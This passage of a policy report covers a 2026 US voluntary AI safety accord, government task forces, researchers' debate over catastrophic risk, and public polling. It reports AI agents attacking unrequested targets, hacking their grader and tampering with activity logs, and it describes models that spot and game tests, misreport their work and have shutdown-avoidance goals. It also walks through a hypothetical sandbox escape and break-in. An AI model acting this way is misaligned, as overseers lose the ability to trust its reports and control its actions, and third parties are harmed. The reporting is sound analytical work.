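| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

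None of the four comes from CAISI or elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Sean Cairncross, who was to lead the working group with Clayton, lost his post as national cyber director the following month.

The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The White House said that the group would exist for 120 days, a period that ends on 12 February 2027. Its first decision was to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the study will cover:

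- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that could be either helpful or harmful;
- "model control and accountability".

The last topic, loss of control, is notable because neither the 2025 Action Plan nor CAISI's original list of risks mentioned it. The White House did not announce a separate deadline for the study, but the Force would need it by 12 February to act on it under the present charter. Sacks will lead the study. Safety researchers may doubt that he is open-minded, given what he has written about "Doomer narratives", but Trump would find a warning from him much harder to dismiss than one from them.

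The Force's leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's committee is to develop a way for companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards).

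The Force has no statutory authority, despite its strict-sounding warning. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Companies would therefore report incidents mainly because officials had asked them to. Biden's reporting duty, which Trump revoked, was binding, though it was not about incidents.

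Kupor said that officials were "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while the government could still check their findings. This would fix one of the Accord's main weaknesses, but on 12 October it was only under discussion.

### Who could enforce anything

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both already had powers that the Force lacks.

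Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so the investigation could uncover problems that the Accord would not require anyone to disclose. Ferguson now leads both the FTC, as its chairman, and the Force's committee on law enforcement.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its functions include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending priorities, writing guidance for prosecutors and acting as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division sit on the task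 force.

The memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI. It names foreign governments, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. A developer that lost control of a model would fall under it only if the company broke a law.

The task force also took over the department's earlier task force against state AI laws. Its officials, who coordinate the punishment of harmful uses of AI, may therefore try to overturn state laws meant to prevent those uses. They will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

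Bracewell thought the new procedures might slow investigations. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open a case involving AI, bring charges or agree a settlement. They do not appear to need its approval, but defence lawyers would gain another office to lobby.

### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. The White House then announced several milestones, which CNA and Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reported:

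- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team and hire an external auditor. The companies should also announce how and when they will put technical controls in place in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for these controls. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

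The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed that the controls need auditing standards. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little agreed basis for deciding whether a company has passed. The standards will also come from the companies that have to meet them.

The wording on the board committees is weaker than the rest, since a company that tries and fails to arrange a meeting has still "aimed" to hold one. The final milestone falls 12 days before the Force's charter expires, so unless Trump extends it, the officials who negotiated the dates will have only those 12 days to find out whether the companies met them all.

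At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about encryption were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The joint statement was meant to reassure people, but outsiders could not easily tell from it how much the government's assessment relied on the companies' information.

### Is a voluntary agreement enough?

The most common criticism is that nobody can enforce the Accord. According to an IANS summary, India Narrative argued that the government would depend on companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems independently. The Accord is weaker than Executive Order 14409 in this respect, because a participating company gives access to an auditor it chooses rather than to the government.

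Letting AI companies choose their own auditors is itself a problem, because an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and a company can shop around for a lenient one. American public companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those auditors, and investors can read their opinions. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet.

The findings may also stay inside the company. According to the text, the four layers will give "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended", yet the auditors report to the board and nobody has to publish anything. Hickok's objection to the secrecy of the June order applies here too. The four layers also do not include whistleblower protections, which Oscar Delaney of IAPS had suggested in 2025.

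Some critics of the administration's voluntary approach do not reject it outright. Like Carson and Steinhauser, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order with reservations, according to Fortune (2026). Even OpenAI said at the time that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with wide input. The Accord did not go through such a process, since Congress did not vote on it.

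Supporters can reply that the Accord is quick. The companies agreed to have auditors and internal teams in place about three months after signing, while Congress could easily spend longer than that on a single bill. Zuckerberg called the agreement a starting point for standards across the industry.

A voluntary standard is also easier to change than a law. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model is aligned, so a statute passed now might force companies to keep running tests that researchers later found useless. Companies can update a voluntary standard as the science improves, but they can weaken it just as easily when competition increases.

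The best argument for the Accord is probably what it covers. It appears to be the second Trump administration's first agreement with companies to monitor alignment, and it makes them responsible for actions their models take without instruction, whereas the Action Plan and the June order concentrated on people who misuse AI. Trump also signed it 15 days after calling an AI takeover a hoax, so the companies got him to endorse precautions against a related danger.

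Voluntary promises can also make later rules easier to adopt. Biden had commitments from 15 companies in 2023 before he issued his executive order, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). That precedent is only somewhat encouraging, because the order lasted less than 15 months. But a company that has already hired auditors and set up a board committee has less reason to fight a law that requires them.

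The Accord could also make existing liability law more effective. If an auditor warns a board in writing about a fault and the company does nothing, its lawyers will find it hard to argue later that nobody knew. But executives might respond by asking auditors to put less in writing.

The critics are right that the Accord would not stop a company determined to release a dangerous model. It is more likely to help a company that wants to be careful but has become careless, and carelessness is a common cause of accidents.

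### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose a company is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. It gives the model a target inside a simulated network, but an engineer has misconfigured the network, so the model can reach the internet. The model finds another company's server that resembles its target, guesses a password and copies some files.

The internal controls have the best chance of catching this. A block on outgoing connections would prevent the break-in, and an alarm for unusual traffic could let staff stop the test within minutes. However, the engineer's mistake may have disabled both. If so, the agent would complete its task and the test would look successful.

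The internal team might then discover the break-in days or weeks later if it reads the records of test runs. It could also have prevented the break-in by checking the network beforehand. Much depends on whether the team has the authority to delay a test that other employees are rushing to finish.

The external auditor would probably miss the incident, because its job is to judge whether the controls work in general. If it examined a random 50 of 1,000 test runs, it would have a 5% chance of seeing the one that went wrong. It might still notice that the company had no reliable way to keep its test networks sealed, and that finding would help prevent the next incident. The board committee wouldn't catch anything on its own, but it could insist on repairs once it had a report.

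| Who might learn of it | How |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | From an alarm or from the records of the test |
| The board committee | From the internal team or the auditor, as the Accord provides |
| The federal government | From the developer, if it does what the Force has asked |
| The company that was hacked | From its own security staff, or from the developer |
| The public | From any of the others, if they choose to disclose it |

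Other laws could impose further duties, especially if the files contained personal data. Prosecution would be harder, despite the June order's instruction to pursue people who hack with AI. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intent, and in this case nobody at the developer meant to break into anything.

The company whose files the agent copied could sue for damages, the remedy Vance and Kupor prefer. But it would have to know whose agent had broken in, and the Accord does not require the developer to tell it.

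## The safety researchers' case and their disagreements

Dario Amodei signed the Accord for Anthropic in September 2026. Two months later he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many safety researchers agree with him, but they disagree with one another about how likely a catastrophe is and whether companies should slow down or stop. Some prominent AI researchers think the fear of a catastrophe is misplaced.

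The case for taking catastrophe seriously has five steps, and a critic can challenge any one of them without disputing the rest.

### 1. AI capabilities are rising fast

The speed of AI progress matters because laws, tests and defences take time to develop. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton said that people once expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, and that many researchers now expect it in "only a few", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

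The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from coding to other kinds of work. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter described a benchmark of real paid projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. The best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of them, even though agents were scoring highly on narrower tests. Newer models probably do better, but a high score still does not guarantee useful work. Hinton's forecasts are also opinions, and researchers who talk to one another can all become more excited at once.

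### 2. AI increasingly builds AI

Chan, Winter and colleagues make the most careful version of this claim in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. An "intelligence explosion" would compress years of AI progress into months or less.

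It would come from AI systems building better AI systems, the feedback loop behind the "rapid take-off" that Sacks doubted in 2025. Once a system matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. A simplified model shows why 1 is the dividing line:

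- Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of the software, so that S = Rʳ.
- Once AI does all the research, better software means more research per day, so R grows at a rate proportional to S.
- The percentage growth of S is then proportional to Rʳ⁻¹.

If r is below 1, growth slows as research accumulates. If r is 1, growth stays constant, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. With r at 1.5, for example, growth is twice as fast once total research has quadrupled.

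Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The paper acknowledges several possible obstacles. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and nobody yet knows whether those experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training a large model can also take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. The estimates of r rely on limited historical data, so they may not hold for a workforce of AI systems.

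### 3. Training does not reliably produce the intended goals

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well, not by writing a goal into it, and different internal aims can produce the same scores. Similarly, a student who wants to learn and one who only wants good marks may hand in equally good essays, but they will behave differently later, when nobody is marking their work.

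Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a similar statement, that no lab has solved alignment, in describing a debate inside OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026) reports that Bengio has warned about machines with their own "preservation goals". The concern is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

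Amodei's main example is the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. This shows that training had not produced the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but it is less clear that the agents had goals of their own. They may have been pursuing a high score on their assigned task, which is dangerous but different from wanting to survive.

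Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, according to NDTV. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges from AI systems improving themselves. This step is therefore partly a prediction about systems nobody has built, and a critic can reasonably ask why methods that mostly work now would stop working.

### 4. Tests can mislead

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers learn very little from a good result. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

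People can make tests misleading too. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that companies couldn't easily game. He claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

However, tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a contrived scenario may provoke behaviour that would hardly ever occur in ordinary use. Flawed tests still find problems, and Mowshowitz says the companies' own risk reports often contain embarrassing or very alarming facts. The unreliability of tests is a good argument for better tests and independent testers, but not evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

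### 5. Competition weakens caution

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, put most weight on this step. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Fortune (2026) describes the reasoning as a wish to "get there first", since each company believes its rivals would be less responsible.

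Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down. But a company loses customers and staff if it alone slows down and gains them if it alone speeds up, so each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can cause a "race to the bottom" but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

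Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay among the leading developers for its example to influence other companies, and that this encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, copying them would not help enough. David Sacks argued in 2025 that competition is a safeguard that keeps any one company from becoming too powerful. Competition could have both effects, spreading power among companies while also rushing them.

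The argument depends on some of its five steps more than others. If AI did not speed up AI research, the other problems would remain, but people would have longer to solve them. A terrorist could misuse a model that does exactly what its user wants, so the risk of misuse does not depend on models having unintended goals. Extinction through loss of control requires the most conditions, because training and testing would both have to fail in a system far more capable than today's.

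### The warnings of July to November 2026

Employees of the leading companies made the first of these warnings together on 28 July, when 1,134 of them published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and his co-founders Clark and Jared Kaplan signed it, and the number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to a count that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

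A passage of the letter quoted by Reece (2026) says only that society may need "the option to buy time", so a person could sign without believing that the option should be used yet. This probably helps explain why so many people signed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

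Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years, was much blunter on 8 September. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he adds that executives soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Axios reported that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

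A writer at Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had offered no "receipts". The criticism is fair for Coxon's claim about private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. But Hubinger publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues held the belief, and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

By the count of another Fortune (2026) article, this was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. Some of the others were recent:

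- Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, wrote that it had been "literally my day job to think about how to stop that", according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.
- Joe Benton of Anthropic's alignment team said three days after Coxon's post that he had resigned two weeks earlier. He told the public that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, the Los Angeles Times reported.
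- Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, according to Semafor.

Christiano's warning is probably the most informative because he changed his mind, and listeners learn less about what is new from someone who has always been alarmed. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe.

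In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown because of the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face incident. He says he thought a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

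Four days later Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited him along with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident (Stan 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl". Asked how long Congress had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

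Sanders had invited both parties, but Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican to attend, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report. Kennedy said Congress should take the danger seriously even if the chance were 1%, but that it was not ready to attempt a global solution. He had asked the Senate to fast-track a bill meant to keep AI agents under human control, but fellow Republican Rand Paul had blocked it.

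### What a stated probability of extinction measures

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a measure of his own confidence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence. His number is therefore closer to the odds he would consider fair in a bet.

The estimate is also a minimum, so it is compatible with believing the true figure is 60%. A 10% risk over a decade would be about 1% a year if spread evenly, but Hubinger would not spread it evenly because he thinks present models pose little risk. The estimate covers only the death of every human, so it excludes a pandemic that kills a billion people or a permanent loss of control that people survive.

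Hinton is well informed, so his remark that 10% was "not unreasonable" supports Hubinger's number. But it isn't an independent estimate, because two people who have read the same research and talked to many of the same colleagues can easily make the same mistake.

The probability of disaster also depends on what developers and governments do next. For this reason, Amodei rejects the idea of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. An estimate that assumes strong regulation should be lower than one that assumes none, but people who quote such estimates rarely state what they assume.

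The numbers are still useful for judging the stakes. If Kennedy's hypothetical 1% were correct, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives in a world of roughly 8 billion people. Governments take expensive precautions against much smaller losses. However, the 80 million figure is only as reliable as the 1%, which is a guess.

### What they ask of the government

Anthropic has the most detailed proposals, set out in a framework it published in June and summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would require qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

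The rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, but the financial conditions would exempt universities and small start-ups. This partly answers the objection that safety rules harm small firms.

By November Amodei also wanted rules that apply before release. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative blog post hostile to the plan, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either activity. This would close a gap in rules that apply only at release, which would not cover incidents like the OpenAI agents' escape during an internal test.

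Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If every generation had to wait, a company could complete at most four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. It has also delayed training its next model until January.

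Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. He wrote that they "can check at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company is following its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for a law, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

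The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give the job to independent government auditors and add a federal "kill switch" to shut down agents in an emergency.

Chan and colleagues are more tentative. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how quickly it is advancing and what incidents have occurred. Officials would also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres, and emergency plans for a loss of control. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

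| Demand | Who supports it | How far it would go |
|---|---|---|
| Binding tests | Amodei | A government could block a model's release or its internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, sponsors of the Frontier Act; Chan and colleagues as an option | Outsiders could check daily practice inside a company |
| Incident reporting | Anthropic; Chan and colleagues as an option | Under Anthropic's plan, companies would report serious security incidents within 15 days |
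| Ability to slow development | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei, Hinton | From tools kept in reserve to a mandatory waiting period |
| Outright halt | Signatories of an October 2025 statement, Sanders | A ban on superintelligence, but not on all AI |

Many people appear in more than one row. Hinton, for example, signed the October 2025 statement, called for a slowdown and co-wrote the paper on automated research.

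Some of these demands conflict with the administration's plans. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas Trump's December 2025 order seeks a national standard that overrides state laws. Vance prefers to start with product liability. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, because he does not think the threat of lawsuits is enough to ensure safety. He also says agreements between companies to limit the pace of progress are "legally challenging" without government support, and Vance has said he would oppose shielding AI companies from antitrust law.

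### Slow down or stop?

The October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety, according to The Decoder. The difference may be small in practice, because nobody yet knows how to meet the requirement.

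Coxon also appears open to a halt. According to NDTV, the exchange around his resignation included a warning that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Sanders went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

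Mowshowitz thinks this confuses a pause by American companies alone with a pause that includes China. The first could help China, but the second would not have that problem, and Amodei has not clearly said whether he would want it. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei has not explained why he is confident that AI can be made safe, or how Anthropic would find out if it could not. Anthropic would need to recognise this to keep its promise to stop.

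This quarrel began well before September. In January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk that led people to demand extreme measures without enough evidence. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* called the label a slur. In September, officials were using the same word to dismiss warnings like Amodei's.

### Researchers who think the fear is misplaced

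Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he rejects their warnings. He considers discussions of existential risk ridiculous, according to *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, a New York Times opinion piece from October 2025. In 2023 he called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence". He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world well.

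If LeCun is right, developers will need a different kind of system before the most extreme scenarios become possible, and they may be able to design it to be safer. But his argument does less to rule out misuse, because a model can find flaws in software without understanding the physical world as well as a person does.

LeCun's views on regulation are also close to the White House's. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent action on AI in November 2025, LeCun replied on social media that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy. LeCun fears new rules would drive out openly released models, which Sacks also values.

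Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They would call electricity normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish AI methods from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Adoption takes decades even when methods improve quickly, so they expect society to have time to adapt. They predict that people and organisations will stay in charge and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

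Narayanan and Kapoor may disagree with Hubinger less than they appear to. They do not try to quantify probabilities, and describe what they consider the median outcome, with about half the possibilities better and half worse. A person could accept that median and still think there was a 10% chance of something terrible. They disagree more sharply on policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb shocks whatever their source.

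That is close to Kratsios's argument that rules based on speculative risks can do harm. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss catastrophic risk as a hoax, and they regard reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal in itself. Their paper also predates the Hugging Face incident. The incident counts against the idea that companies already keep their most advanced systems under control, though it does not refute a prediction of gradual adoption over decades.

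Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doubts the technology but still wants strict rules for it. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger will not fix this. In August 2025 he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, so doubts about one model may not hold for the next.

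Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that AI needed an FDA-style safety review before wide deployment, and he signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He supports such measures because he fears companies will put unreliable systems in charge of things that matter, whereas Hubinger fears systems that become extremely capable. Marcus is much closer to Amodei than to Sacks on regulation, although he and Sacks both think predictions of imminent superintelligence are overblown.

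Others object to the way the companies talk. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Coxon and Hubinger with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates. But if a company's own head of alignment science believes that its product could kill everyone, the natural response is to inspect the company more closely, whether he is right or badly mistaken.

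Mandatory incident reports may be the easiest demand for both camps to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, and Chan and colleagues want governments to see what happens inside the companies. If AI is a normal technology, the reports should mostly describe ordinary faults that developers can fix. If Hubinger is right, the reports would probably be among the first places where officials could see the evidence.

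## What Americans think of the risk and of the government's handling

In September 2026, Trump called AI catastrophe a hoax and blamed Democrats for it. In national polls, voters in both parties express concern about AI. Republicans worry somewhat less than Democrats and are far less likely to criticise Trump, but most of them see a danger and most want rules.

### How many people think AI could end humanity

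A Politico poll was under way when Trump published his posts. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about 70% of Kamala Harris voters gave one of these answers, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The share who were almost certain was the same in both groups. Only 26% of the public thought AI leaders were issuing warnings about this risk as a marketing stunt.

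Other pollsters got anything from 27% to 73%, depending largely on what they asked:

- 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.
- 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The Reuters/Ipsos survey ran for six days and ended on 5 October 2026.
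- 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, in a 2026 survey by YouGov that did not limit the question to AI. The figure was 46% for Democrats and 37% for Republicans.
- 27% of registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 of them between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

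The second and last of these polls can be compared because both covered registered voters. Reuters/Ipsos had found roughly the same 62% in August 2025, so opinion probably did not collapse by June 2026 and then recover. Most of the 35-point gap more likely comes from the difference between "could" and "likely". A voter who put the chance of extinction at 15%, close to what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said, should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

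It is also unclear how many respondents are thinking of superintelligence. Android Central (2025) reported a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, conducted on 23–27 October 2025, in which 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, which seems closer to Bessent's view than to Hubinger's.

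The stable Reuters/Ipsos figure also suggests that the warnings of September 2026 did not create the fear, which is evidence against the "psyop" theory of Sacks and his podcast co-hosts. Opinion of AI in general may have improved slightly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. That is a small change over one month, and Navigator is not neutral, because it also publishes guidance on political messages.

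### Jobs, privacy and children worry more people

More voters worry about AI's threat to jobs than about its threat to human survival. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). When the Foundation for American Innovation had people choose between worrying about economic disruption and worrying about AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption.

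More Americans are also concerned about some less dramatic harms than about extinction. In the YouGov survey on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, each about twice the share concerned about the end of the human race.

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of the two issues they cared about most. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI would probably cause extinction but did not include it. Some of them may feel powerless, though according to Jain's headline they "don't care". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

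Preventing loss of control gets much more support when people can rate several goals separately. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. But keeping AI under human control is an easy goal to endorse, since hardly anyone would argue against it.

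Opposition to data centres combines worries about AI with worries about prices. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 adults and asked those who opposed local data centres why. They report in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the most common reason was the environment (28%), followed by noise and other effects on quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and the industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%).

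### Support for rules that slow AI down

Large majorities want safety rules even when the question mentions a trade-off. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% considered it less important. When Gallup asked a similar question in 2025, 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules on safety and data security, and 11% were unsure, leaving about 80% who wanted to keep the rules.

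The downside of rules in these questions is slower progress, whereas Trump's objection is about letting China get ahead. In the same Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people want both the rules and the lead, but they weren't asked to choose between the two. The AP-NORC poll offers partial evidence of their priorities. Slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important, far below the figure for human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition highly important.

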